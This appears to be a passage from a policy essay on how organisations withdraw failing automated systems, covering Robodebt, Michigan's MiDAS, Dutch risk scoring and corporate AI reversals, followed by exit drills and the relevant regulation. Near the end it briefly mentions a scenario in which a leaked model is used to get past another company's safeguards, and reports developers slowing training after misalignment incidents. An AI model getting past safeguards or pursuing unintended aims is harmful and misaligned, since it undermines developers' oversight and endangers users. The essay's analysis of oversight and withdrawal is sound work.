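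In 2021, the Federal Court judge who approved a class-action settlement said the Robodebt scheme had unlawfully collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The Royal Commission said the scheme had left people "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, barnoldlaw, 2023).

The department could have stopped the automation without a replacement. Nobody relied on receiving a debt notice, so almost none of the work had to continue, and staff could have gone back to checking pay records in a smaller number of cases. The department delayed because officials were unwilling to stop.

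Michigan's unemployment agency stopped automating fraud rulings sooner. In October 2013 it began using software called MiDAS, which ruled that people had committed fraud, and nobody reviewed the decisions. The agency was short of money, having owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Claimants challenged the rulings in a federal lawsuit in April 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) says the automatic rulings ended that August, after which only trained staff could decide that someone had committed fraud.

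The agency then reviewed its old decisions. AP (2017) reported that 93% of the rulings the computer had made alone were wrong. The agency also began checking about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. Of the first 14,454, it overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of those, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the figures don't measure how much the staff helped. But an error rate of nearly half shows that involving a person did not make the decisions reliable.

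Four months after the lawsuit, Michigan switched off only one function of MiDAS, its automatic fraud rulings. Staff could take over those rulings, but the agency still needed software to process claims. More than eight years after the lawsuit, in a letter of December 2023, the agency's director was still describing work on a $78 million replacement for MiDAS (Dale, 2023). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) partly blamed its slowness in making changes on an ageing system and dependence on a supplier.

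People harmed by MiDAS waited much longer for compensation than for the rulings to stop. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, and that the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a 2015 lawsuit.

The Dutch tax authority withdrew its risk-scoring model completely, but only after seven years. According to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021), the authority used the model from April 2013 to July 2020, and the model gave applicants with low incomes higher risk scores. Staff then examined the high-scoring applications, so the authority could have kept checking claims without the model.

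*Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (Dutch News, May 2019) reported that the privacy regulator was investigating whether tax officials had used ethnic profiling to choose whom to investigate. The tax authority had already tried to fix its model by removing nationality from it in October 2018. It did not finish deleting its data on dual nationality until mid-2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

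Withdrawing the model earlier would not have prevented all the harm. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes officials wrongly demanding repayments from 2004, nine years before they started using the model. They often demanded everything a family had ever received because of a small mistake, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Officials used the model to help choose whom to investigate, but harsh rules and their own decisions caused much of the harm.

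### Companies that kept the automation

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them because of a new AI voice bot for customer calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Union members said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to call the 45 jobs redundant.

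Even the bank's own figure seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If one person handles 40 calls a day, 2,000 calls a week is the work of ten people. The jobs may have included other duties, but this check would have taken a few minutes.

The affected staff could choose to stay in their jobs, so the bank didn't have to recruit or train replacements. The bank reversed the job cuts but kept automating. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes the bank extending an AI system that directs customers to the right support.

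Klarna, a Swedish payments company, probably made the best-known corporate reversal, though it kept nearly all its automation. In February 2024 it said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and handling two-thirds of customer service chats (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person.

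The recruitment drive Siemiatkowski announced had begun with two people. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), Klarna was still using a few thousand human agents employed by other companies. Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson quoted in Ivanova's *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025) called the company "very much still AI-first".

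Later that year, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 people, 22% more than before the supposed reversal. Customer Experience Dive reports that the chatbot had saved Klarna $60 million by then. Quarterly spending on customer service and operations had still risen by 19% in a year, from $42 million to $50 million. Revenue rose by 26% over the same period, so Klarna may have had more customers to serve. An analyst at the research company Forrester said customers had complained about generic answers, but Klarna said customer satisfaction had not fallen.

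Ford also added people while keeping its AI. In June 2026 it admitted that automated quality checks had not worked as well as it expected. It had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). The chief executive, Jim Farley, put the savings on warranties and recalls at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. But a Ford spokesperson told Bussewitz (*What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, 2026) that AI had also contributed to the improvement, so the savings can't be credited to the engineers alone.

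McDonald's fully reversed its use of AI to take drive-through orders. Ivanova reports that the company ended the effort in 2024 after a three-year trial. The system made mistakes such as adding bacon to an ice cream and ordering 260 Chicken McNuggets for one customer. McDonald's had installed it in only about 100 restaurants, and staff still took the orders everywhere else, so the company had plenty of people who knew how to do the job.

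### How long the reversals took

The table leaves out Ford, because it did not withdraw anything and the date of its first clear warning is unknown.

| Case | First clear warning | What the organisation stopped | Delay | Who pushed for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | End of 2016 | Debts based only on averaging, November 2019 | Almost 3 years | Claimants in court, government lawyers |
| MiDAS | April 2015 | Automatic fraud rulings, August 2015 | 4 months | Claimants in court |
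| Dutch risk scoring | May 2019 | The whole model, July 2020 | 14 months | Press, parliament, privacy regulator |
| Commonwealth Bank | July 2025 | 45 job cuts, August 2025 | About a month | Union |
| Klarna | Unknown | Its freeze on hiring service staff, May 2025 | At most 15 months after the February 2024 announcement | Chief executive, perhaps customers |
| McDonald's | Unknown | The whole trial, 2024 | At most 3 years | The company |

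The delays depend heavily on what counts as a clear warning. Robodebt stopped about five years after the official's doubts in 2014, but eight months after the legal advice of March 2019. The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in August 2017, almost three years before the model was withdrawn, but the criticism was about how officials treated one group of parents, not how the model selected families.

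Robodebt fits the hypothesis well. The people who received debt notices were often poor, and many could not afford to contest them. The department was trying to save money, so a false debt that someone paid looked like a success. The Dutch case also fits. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how families tried for years to get justice and failed.

MiDAS fits this pattern less well. Unemployed people in Michigan had no more power than welfare recipients in Australia, and the agency could charge penalties of up to four times the disputed benefit, so false rulings could bring in money. Yet the agency ended the automatic rulings within four months of the federal lawsuit. The lawsuit probably explains the difference, though the agency may have had other reasons.

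Among the businesses, McDonald's took up to three years to end its trial, even though customers could complain on the spot. The trial was small, so the mistakes cost the company little, and it may have hoped the software would improve. The Commonwealth Bank reversed its automation fastest, but its workers forced the decision. They could see that calls were rising, and their union could take the bank to a tribunal.

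Whether someone can compel the owner to answer therefore seems to explain reversals better than whether the owner is a company or an agency. In Michigan and at the Commonwealth Bank, people who knew about the problem could take it to a court or tribunal, and the owner gave way within months. The Australian department delayed a judge's ruling by dropping Masterton's debt. This explanation is close to what Tran calls authoritative corrigibility, where evidence reaches a body that can require a correction. Six cases are too few to separate it from other explanations, such as how much the owner stood to lose.

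Agencies sometimes face consequences for their mistakes, but much later. The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim, which would total €780 million for 26,000 families. According to Dachwitz, in *Dutch government to pay million Euro fine over racist data discrimination*, the privacy regulator's fine was €2.75 million. That is about €106 per family. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, six months after the model was withdrawn. Officials in 2017 could have taken these consequences into account only if they had expected them.

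In all six cases, the organisation still had people who could do the work, or could stop the work without much harm. None had cut its staff as deeply as the invented benefits office. The delays therefore mostly measure how long organisations take to decide, and one without a fallback would need more time after deciding. The exception is the rest of MiDAS, which Michigan wanted to replace but was still using years later.

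### Failures that nobody counts

News reports make reversals look more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 AI systems fail and their owners withdraw 100. Newspapers report on 20 of the withdrawals, because a company admitting a mistake is a good story, and on five of the 900 failed systems still running. A reader who collected every article would find 25 failures, 20 of them reversed, and conclude that organisations withdraw 80% of failed systems, when the true figure is 10%.

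The same problem makes delays look shorter, because a failing system that is still running has no withdrawal date. An average delay calculated in 2018 would have had to leave out Robodebt, then in its fourth year. Similar systems may be missing from the table today. When Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) appeared, the Dutch government was still using other unregulated algorithms in public services. Some of these may have worked well, but nobody could tell without an investigation.

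Some reversals also go uncounted. Lucy Beaumont, an executive at the staff-testing company SHL, told Bussewitz that companies don't always publicise their reversals, especially when shareholders had welcomed the original cuts. The true rate of reversal could therefore be higher or lower than the known cases suggest. Quiet failures, like that of the sepsis tool, are probably missed more often than reversals, since a company that rehires people at least knows it has done so.

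Surveys of disappointing projects don't show how often organisations withdraw automation that fails. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only one AI project in four had delivered its promised return. The rest had not necessarily failed, since a project can miss an ambitious target and still be useful, and the figure doesn't show how many were withdrawn. A better study would list every system that a group of organisations introduced in a given year, test each one independently, and record several years later which of the faulty ones were still running.

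### How many people get their jobs back

The most reliable figures on rehiring come from employment records. Visier, which sells staff-management software, analysed records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. About 5.3% of those laid off returned to the same employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 and had recently risen, but Visier couldn't tell why. The data cover 2018 to 2024 and count people who returned within 15 months, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*. They include layoffs for every reason, and most happened before employers commonly blamed AI, so the 5.3% is mainly a rate of rehiring after layoffs that had little to do with AI.

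Surveys that ask specifically about AI give much higher numbers. The recruitment company Robert Half found that 32% of US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI later restored the same or similar roles (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find jobs, surveyed 600 human resources staff and found that two in three employers that had cut jobs because of AI were rehiring (Tilo, 2026, *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*).

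These percentages are shares of employers, while Visier's is a share of workers. An employer that cut 100 jobs and restored one counts the same in Robert Half's figure as one that restored all 100. Among managers who had restored roles, 39% gave increased business demand as a reason, so some of the rehiring happened because the company was growing, not because AI had failed.

In SHL's survey, 19.1% of American respondents said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them back. The online survey covered 1,029 employed Americans and 1,007 employed Britons, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

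The American figure is almost certainly far too high. About 160 million people in the United States have jobs, so 19.1% would be around 30 million. Hong reports that employers cited AI in 54,836 announced job cuts in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 176,000 in total. The survey result would mean that employers asked back more than 170 times as many people as they said they were cutting. Many AI-related cuts are never announced, but that can't plausibly explain the whole difference. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, or clicked through the questions without reading them.

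Forecasts deserve even less weight, because they don't count anything that has happened. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of AI layoffs, often by hiring abroad or at lower wages. Forrester also sells advice to companies making these decisions. Visier found that people who returned got a 5% pay rise, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. This could be consistent with Forrester's forecast of lower wages, because Visier followed people who returned to their old employer, while Forrester includes jobs that go to somebody else.

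The difference matters to an organisation that is counting on rehiring former staff. The invented benefits office needs eight more people to handle its urgent claims. At Visier's rate, about four of the 70 trained caseworkers who left would come back. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* puts the average time before people return at just under six months, but the office would exceed its five-day limit for urgent claims after 20 working days.

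The office might do better than that if it contacted all 70 at once, because Visier counted people who returned, and most of the others probably never received an offer. In SHL's survey, only 8% of those asked back said they would refuse under any circumstances, although 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. Former caseworkers would need less training than new recruits, but they would have gone up to two years without deciding a claim.

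## How an exit is kept usable, and what it costs

The benefits office has to prepare its exit while the AI system is still working, because it can't count on getting its former caseworkers back in time. It also has to prepare more than one part of the exit. Skilled staff weren't enough for the hospitals hit by ransomware, which had no access to their systems. The Finnish accountants didn't know that a step was missing, even though they could open their old files.

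### Keeping people able to do the work

Caseworkers keep a skill by using it. The office could have each of them decide claims without the AI system one day a week, recording each decision before seeing the system's answer. If the two differed, a senior colleague would work out which was right. This review would help the caseworker learn and also check the system.

What people practise matters. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand, but they had more trouble working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that hand control remained strong even among pilots who said they rarely practised it. Caseworkers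 should therefore concentrate their practice on the thinking part of the job, which is choosing the rule that applies and noticing missing evidence, rather than on filling in forms.

A required minimum makes practice harder to skip. US airline pilots may carry passengers only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The office could similarly require each caseworker to decide 40 claims alone every quarter, and count only those who did so as part of its fallback. But the pilots' rule sets no minimum time for flying by hand, and caseworkers could likewise meet their requirement by choosing easy claims. The office would have to set the mix of claims as well as the number.

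New recruits should learn the job before they get the AI system. The office could give them access once they had passed a test of deciding claims on their own. In *‘AI gravity’ is pulling you toward dependency. Here’s how to push back*, Stackpole reports that Eric So of MIT suggests using AI as a tutor that withholds answers. The advice is general and isn't backed by a workplace trial, but it fits the school experiment in which pupils with a hint-giving tutor did no worse in the exam. The drawback is a slower start. If a recruit could be useful with AI after two weeks, the office would lose about 15 weeks of that person's faster work by requiring four months of training first.

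### Having enough people

The office could keep more caseworkers than it needs day to day, or have a way to get more quickly, such as a reserve list of former caseworkers who have agreed to return at short notice in exchange for a yearly fee and a few refresher days. If the office expected half of them to turn up, it would need 16 people on the list to get eight.

An organisation that withdraws an AI system could also borrow staff. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Business continuity and exit plans* describes good practice from its 2019 review of British insurers' contingency plans. Some insurers proposed to work together if a supplier they shared failed. Others had contracts that let them take over the supplier's employees. Such arrangements work less well when several customers need the same people at once.

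The office can also reduce the work that cannot wait. Before the withdrawal, it needs to agree on a ranked list of tasks, with urgent claims at the top. Renewals for people whose circumstances seldom change might go near the bottom. If the law allowed, the office could extend those awards for two months without a fresh decision and correct any overpayments later. That would waste some money but take almost no caseworker time.

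### Keeping the technology replaceable

An organisation can switch suppliers faster if it keeps its own data and test set, a collection of past cases with answers that experts have checked. It should keep some of these cases secret from suppliers, because a model trained on them would score well on the test without being better at the job.

The office's software could also send its requests through a common interface, a layer of code that translates them for whichever model is in use. To switch models, programmers would then change one connection instead of dozens. They would still have to retest the prompts, as the Pentagon's experience suggests.

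The office can roll back to an older version of the system only if it can run that version. A customer that rents a model usually depends on the supplier to keep old versions available. One possible protection is escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it if the supplier fails. The PRA mentions escrow as a temporary measure. An old copy also needs security updates.

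A second supplier is more useful if the office already sends it some work. If 5% of claims went to the second model every day, the office would know that the connection worked, that the security approval was still valid and that staff were used to its mistakes.

### Recording what the system does unasked

A manual that describes only what staff ask the system to do will leave out steps the system takes without being asked, like the one the Finnish firm lost. To find these steps, the office could follow 50 claims through the system and record everything that changed, including letters sent, dates set and entries in other databases. Someone who had never used the system would then process the same claims from the written procedure. Any difference in the results would point to a missing instruction or a mistake.

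The office would also need to find out who uses the system's outputs. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, which reproduces advice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends working out the effects of a shutdown upstream and downstream. For example, a housing department might be using the office's AI risk scores to decide which tenants to visit, without anyone at the office knowing.

### Deciding who can stop it, and when

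Someone needs the authority to switch the system off without calling a meeting, and a deputy needs the same authority for nights and holidays. The PRA expects banks and insurers to decide in advance who can activate an exit plan, and to choose warning indicators that could trigger it.

Suppose the benefits system normally gets 2% of decisions wrong. Each week caseworkers redo a random sample of 200 decisions and would expect to find about four errors. If the office set its threshold at 10 errors, it would have a false alarm in fewer than one week in 100. If the error rate rose to 8%, the office would have about a 96% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week.

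Checking 200 claims a week, at eight claims a day, takes 25 days of staff time, which is a lot for an office with 30 caseworkers. But these can be the same claims the caseworkers decide for practice, so the office would spend that time only once.

Managers who set a threshold in advance find it harder to explain away bad results. They can still raise the threshold when the system gets close to it, so changing it should require approval from someone who doesn't benefit from keeping the system running.

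### A removal drill

A drill tests all these preparations together. The benefits office might start with ten caseworkers for two days.

1. The office decides who will take part, how long the drill will last and what would end it early, such as an urgent claim waiting more than two days. Managers write down how many claims they expect the team to finish.
2. The person with the authority to stop the system gives the order. Technicians cut the team off from the system, including any results that reach it through other software, and record how long this takes.
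3. The team works from the written procedures. Staff can't save difficult claims for later, as they might in a short outage.
4. The office measures output per person, errors and recovery time, meaning how long the team takes to reach a steady pace that would cover the essential work. To count errors, experienced colleagues decide a sample of the claims again without seeing the first decision.
5. Technicians reconnect the system, and staff check how it handles the claims that arrived during the drill before they rely on it again.
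6. The office gives each problem to a named person with a deadline, then repeats the part of the drill that failed.

In a hypothetical first drill, the team processes six claims per person a day instead of eight because half of them have no password for the income database. They also discover that the AI system had been sending letters to landlords automatically. The office could fix the passwords in an afternoon and add the letters to its procedures. Either problem would be much worse to discover during a real withdrawal.

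A small drill is better at finding broken steps than at measuring accuracy. Ten people deciding eight claims a day would finish 160 claims in two days. If eight of them were wrong, the measured error rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%. The office would need results from several drills, or from its weekly practice, to get a better estimate.

Two days would also miss monthly and yearly work. The office could give the team last year's records, ask them to produce the annual report by hand, and compare the result with the original. If the Finnish accounting firm had done this while its old software was still running, it would probably have noticed the missing allocations before any client did.

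Later drills should involve more people, last longer and come with less warning. The office may have to remove the system at a bad time, and a drill that everyone has prepared for doesn't show how well staff would cope then.

### What the rules demand

The strictest of these rules apply to finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires an exit strategy for any outside IT service that supports a critical or important function, which would probably include a rented AI model that decided insurance claims. Under Article 28, the firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or back in-house. Article 30 requires contracts to include a transition period,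 during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

DORA requires exit plans to be "sufficiently tested", in proportion to the firm's size and risks. Article 28 doesn't define what is sufficient, so a firm could argue that discussing the plan in a meeting was enough.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed exit", which follows something like a supplier's insolvency. It expects firms to start planning before they sign the contract, to define a successful exit by measures such as cost and time, and to test the plan as far as possible. But a firm that keeps a second copy of its data may focus its test on whether the two copies match, which would not show whether staff could do the work.

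These British expectations may apply differently to AI that a firm buys ready-made. The PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* gives off-the-shelf machine learning models as an example of purchases that may not count as outsourcing. If such a model is important or high-risk, the firm still needs controls as strong as those for outsourced work.

NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary. Besides procedures for phasing AI out, its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for working mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that isn't performing as intended, and for people who understand their responsibility to use them. It also asks organisations to consider workable non-AI alternatives and to have contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers. NIST wants evidence that a system can fail safely, but this doesn't test the people who would take over.

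The Playbook that accompanies NIST's framework suggests regularly reviewing backup systems and the thresholds for switching AI off. NIST says organisations can follow as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. It is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards.

The EU AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems, including those that decide whether someone can get public benefits. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore or reverse an output and halt the system safely, for example with a stop button. *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if they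 have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of the three articles requires anyone to practise working without the system.

| Rule | Who follows it | What it asks for | Does it require a test of the exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 28 | EU financial firms | A documented exit plan and alternatives | Yes, but it doesn't define a sufficient test |
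| PRA expectations | UK banks and insurers | Plans for planned and stressed exits | Yes, as far as possible |
| NIST framework | Anyone who chooses to | Ways to deactivate and phase out AI | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | Means to override and stop the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk AI | Correction, withdrawal or recall | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Users of high-risk AI | Competent overseers, suspension if there is a risk | No |

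The AI Act's duties also start later than the EU first planned. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex), moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An EU benefits office that installed a system today and left it largely unchanged could therefore wait until 2030 to comply.

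The Act would require an office to suspend its system if the office found that it was wrongly refusing disabled claimants, but doesn't require the office to prepare for a suspension. An office with 30 caseworkers and no fallback would then leave 60 urgent claims undecided each day.

### Evidence that practice works

People in aviation have worried about this problem the longest. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, encouraged airlines to promote manual flying after an analysis of flight data found that handling errors had increased. A second alert in 2017 urged airlines to encourage manual flying both in training and on ordinary flights (Werfelman, *Maintaining Manual Skills*, 2017). The FAA wanted airlines to include this advice in their policies and reinforce it in proficiency checks.

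These alerts were recommendations. The FAA later planned to survey 324 operators about what they had done in response to the 2017 alert, which suggests it didn't know. A separate US rule, in force since 2019, does require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including flying with unreliable speed readings.

European airlines differ widely in their policies on manual flying. Some require pilots to use full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage them to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude, according to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. The agency recommends manual practice but doesn't think the danger justifies a mandatory directive.

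The best evidence that practice preserves skill comes from comparing pilots who practice different amounts. *Flying the Needles* (2016), the study by Haslbeck and Hoermann that the colonoscopy researchers cited, tested 126 airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

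This seems to conflict with Casner's finding that hand-flying skills last well. Both findings may be right, since a pilot can drift measurably further from the ideal path and still fly acceptably. Haslbeck and Hoermann also tested many more pilots, so they could detect smaller differences.

Neither study tested a policy. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in age or tiredness, and nobody assigned them to their routes at random. A stronger test would follow airlines that introduced manual practice at different times and compare their pilots' errors before and after. Europe's varied policies would make such a study possible.

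Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. It resumed teaching the subject in 2015 because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals.

A fallback can be far worse than the system it replaces and still cover the essential work. A skilled navigator with a sextant can usually find a ship's position to within a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to a few metres. The sextant is good enough for crossing an ocean, though not for entering a harbour in fog.

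The Navy could also learn celestial navigation from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had kept teaching it because merchant officers needed it for their licences. A benefits agency would have more trouble relearning manual work if every other agency had dropped it at the same time.

Reviving the course is weak evidence that sailors could manage without GPS. The first students received only about three hours of teaching, and people forget what they don't practise. Navy navigators can also use a computer program to do the calculations, which would be no help if the computers failed too. To find out whether the training works, the Navy would have to switch off GPS on a real voyage months after the course and measure how far off the navigators' calculated positions were.

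### What a fallback would cost the benefits office

The office needs 38 caseworkers at work to handle 300 urgent claims without the AI system. If a tenth of its staff are away on a typical day, it has to employ 42, 12 more than it has now.

With the system running, 30 caseworkers can handle 1,000 claims a day, or about 33 each. A larger team, with 38 people at work each day, could handle as many and still practise deciding claims without the system. If each person practised one day a week, the team would decide about 1,013 claims a day with the system and 61 without it.

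Suppose a caseworker costs $50,000 a year. The 12 extra people would cost $600,000, and a second supplier, the test set and the drills might add $100,000, bringing the total to $700,000 a year. The office saved $3.5 million a year by cutting 70 jobs, so this fallback would use up a fifth of that. The office would also have to pay once to train anyone who had never learned to decide claims alone. Training ten people for 84 working days each would take about four years of staff time, or roughly $200,000.

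A reserve list would be cheaper, at $32,000 a year to pay 16 former caseworkers $2,000 each. If eight of them returned within ten working days of the shutdown, about 600 urgent claims would be waiting, and a new one would take two days to reach a caseworker, which is within the five-day limit. However, the reservists would have to decide eight claims a day as soon as they arrived, and the office would have nobody to cover for sickness. The 30 permanent staff are also fully occupied, so they could practise only by working overtime.

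Which version of an exit is worth maintaining depends on how likely a withdrawal is and how much harm a delay would do. The same factors determine the value of keeping an option open.

### Drills can make the service worse

If the AI system is better than the caseworkers, some claimants will get worse decisions so that staff can practise. Suppose the system gets 2% of claims wrong and caseworkers working alone get 5% wrong. With 61 practice claims a day, the office would make about two extra mistakes each day. It could catch most of them by comparing each decision with the system's answer before sending it out.

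A full drill, in which the whole enlarged team worked without the system for a day, would be more disruptive. The team would finish the urgent claims but leave about 700 others unfinished. Once the system was back, the office could clear the backlog within three working days by pausing its practice days. An office with only 30 caseworkers would leave 760 claims unfinished, 60 of them urgent, and would need about 23 person-days of overtime to catch up.

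EASA takes this objection seriously in aviation and advises airlines to choose suitable conditions for manual flying, based on weather, traffic and crew workload. It also advises them to use flight data to track how far and how often pilots stray from normal precision, and to adjust the policy if the drawbacks outweigh the advantages. The benefits office could similarly hold its first drills in a quiet week and leave out claims from people at risk of eviction. But staff who practise only under easy conditions may struggle when the work gets harder, so they should also work through difficult old claims, where a mistake can't hurt anyone.

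Some companies already accept the disruption. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off the company's servers at random, mostly during working hours, so that engineers have to build services that can survive a failure. But a film that takes longer to start does far less harm than a late benefit payment, and the program doesn't test people's skills.

### Plans can stay on paper

A manager can write an exit plan in a week and never test it, which seems to happen even where the law requires testing. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) reports that early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found exit strategies that were too general or untested. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Orbiq provides templates for such plans and gives the account second-hand.

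Some exit plans that exist only on paper are easy to recognise, such as Orbiq's example of a plan to move to "a comparable provider" without naming one. Orbiq also warns about plans that take longer than the transition period in the supplier's contract. If the contract guaranteed six months of continued service, a customer that needed seven would have no system for the last month.

Regulators could ask for the results of the last drill instead of the plan, including the date, how many people took part, how much work they completed and what the organisation repaired afterwards. An organisation could still cheat by choosing its best staff and an easy week. An outside auditor could prevent that by picking the day and the participants, but would also need the power to call off the drill if claimants were being harmed.

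## Whether the option to withdraw makes AI safer

A tested exit plan lets an organisation stop using an AI system, but it prevents harm only if someone finds the fault in time and the replacement works better. Five conditions have to hold, and each has failed in at least one case, though not always during a withdrawal.

| Condition | A case where it failed |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | A sepsis tool that seemed accurate in internal tests missed two-thirds of cases |
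| Someone with authority acts | Australian officials kept Robodebt going after lawyers had warned them |
| Removal is faster than the harm | Airwave overcharged by about £700 million while Britain waited for a new radio network |
| People can bear the loss of service | Patients already in hospital when a ransomware attack began were more likely to die |
| The replacement lacks the same fault | In Michigan, nearly half of the reviewed fraud rulings that involved staff were wrong too |

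Suppose the benefits office has only a 20% chance of noticing a fault, but each of the other four conditions has a 95% chance of holding if the ones before it have held. Its exit would then prevent the harm about 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.95⁴). If the office spent its whole budget on drills and made those four conditions certain, the figure would rise only to 20%. Raising the chance of noticing the fault to 60% instead would bring the figure to 49%.

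This calculation suits harms that happen all at once, such as an agent deleting a database. It is too strict for harms that build up slowly, because removing the system late still protects the people it would have harmed afterwards.

An exit can also increase harm by encouraging an organisation to take more risk. Wrongly believing that a system is removable can therefore be more dangerous than knowing that it isn't. In the invented deployment, the system had a 40% chance of being harmful and was worth adopting only with an exit. Without one, the organisation would reject it and cause no harm. A harmful system would do 15 units of harm if the exit worked and 100 if it failed, so the expected harm of adopting the system would be 6 if the exit always worked and 23 if it worked half the time.

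### When a second model has the same weakness

Suppose the office's main model and a second supplier's model each get 2% of claims wrong, or 20 of the 1,000 that arrive each day. If their errors are unrelated, both will get the same claim wrong about twice a week (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.4 a day). If they share half their errors, this will happen ten times a day. Switching to the second model would then correct ten of the main model's daily errors, leave ten uncorrected and introduce ten new ones.

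Shared errors are also harder to notice. An office that compared the two models' answers would investigate the disagreements and take agreement as a good sign, so it would never look at the ten claims that both models got wrong.

Some overlap is likely, since language models learn from much of the same text and their developers use similar methods. Companies can also have similar problems at the same time. In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training after a wave of misalignment incidents (misalignment is when a system pursues aims its developers did not intend). A customer who switched from one company to the other that month might have faced a similar problem.

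Attackers could exploit a weakness that several companies' models share. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, imagine that one company's model leaks and people use it to write requests that get past a second company's safeguards. The second company shuts its model down. It considers keeping the service for trusted customers, but attackers could break into their accounts. Emergency meetings follow on whether other companies' models also have to come off the market. If they do, a customer with three suppliers could lose all three at once.

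### What developers can withdraw, and what they promise

*Deployment corrections*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that developers be able to restrict a released model quickly. They could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. At the time, most work on dangerous models concerned tests before release, but O'Brien and colleagues expected some dangers to appear only later, for example when users connected a model to new tools.

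They wanted developers to have narrow restrictions available because a full shutdown can itself lead to deaths where essential services rely on the model. In another of their scenarios, people use AI agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The developer limits the number of requests per hour but exempts customers it has already approved, such as emergency services.

To act this quickly, a developer would need to set triggers, decide who can order a restriction and define fallbacks for customers before an incident. It would then monitor the model and, after one, repair it before restoring the service. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the proposal and stresses that it depends on set thresholds and continuous monitoring.

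The US government's order of June 2026 shows how a narrow restriction can turn into a shutdown. Anthropic couldn't identify the foreign nationals it had to bar, so it cut off everyone. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that developers might struggle to identify people who reach a model through another company's product. They also said their plan would not work for models that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls access.

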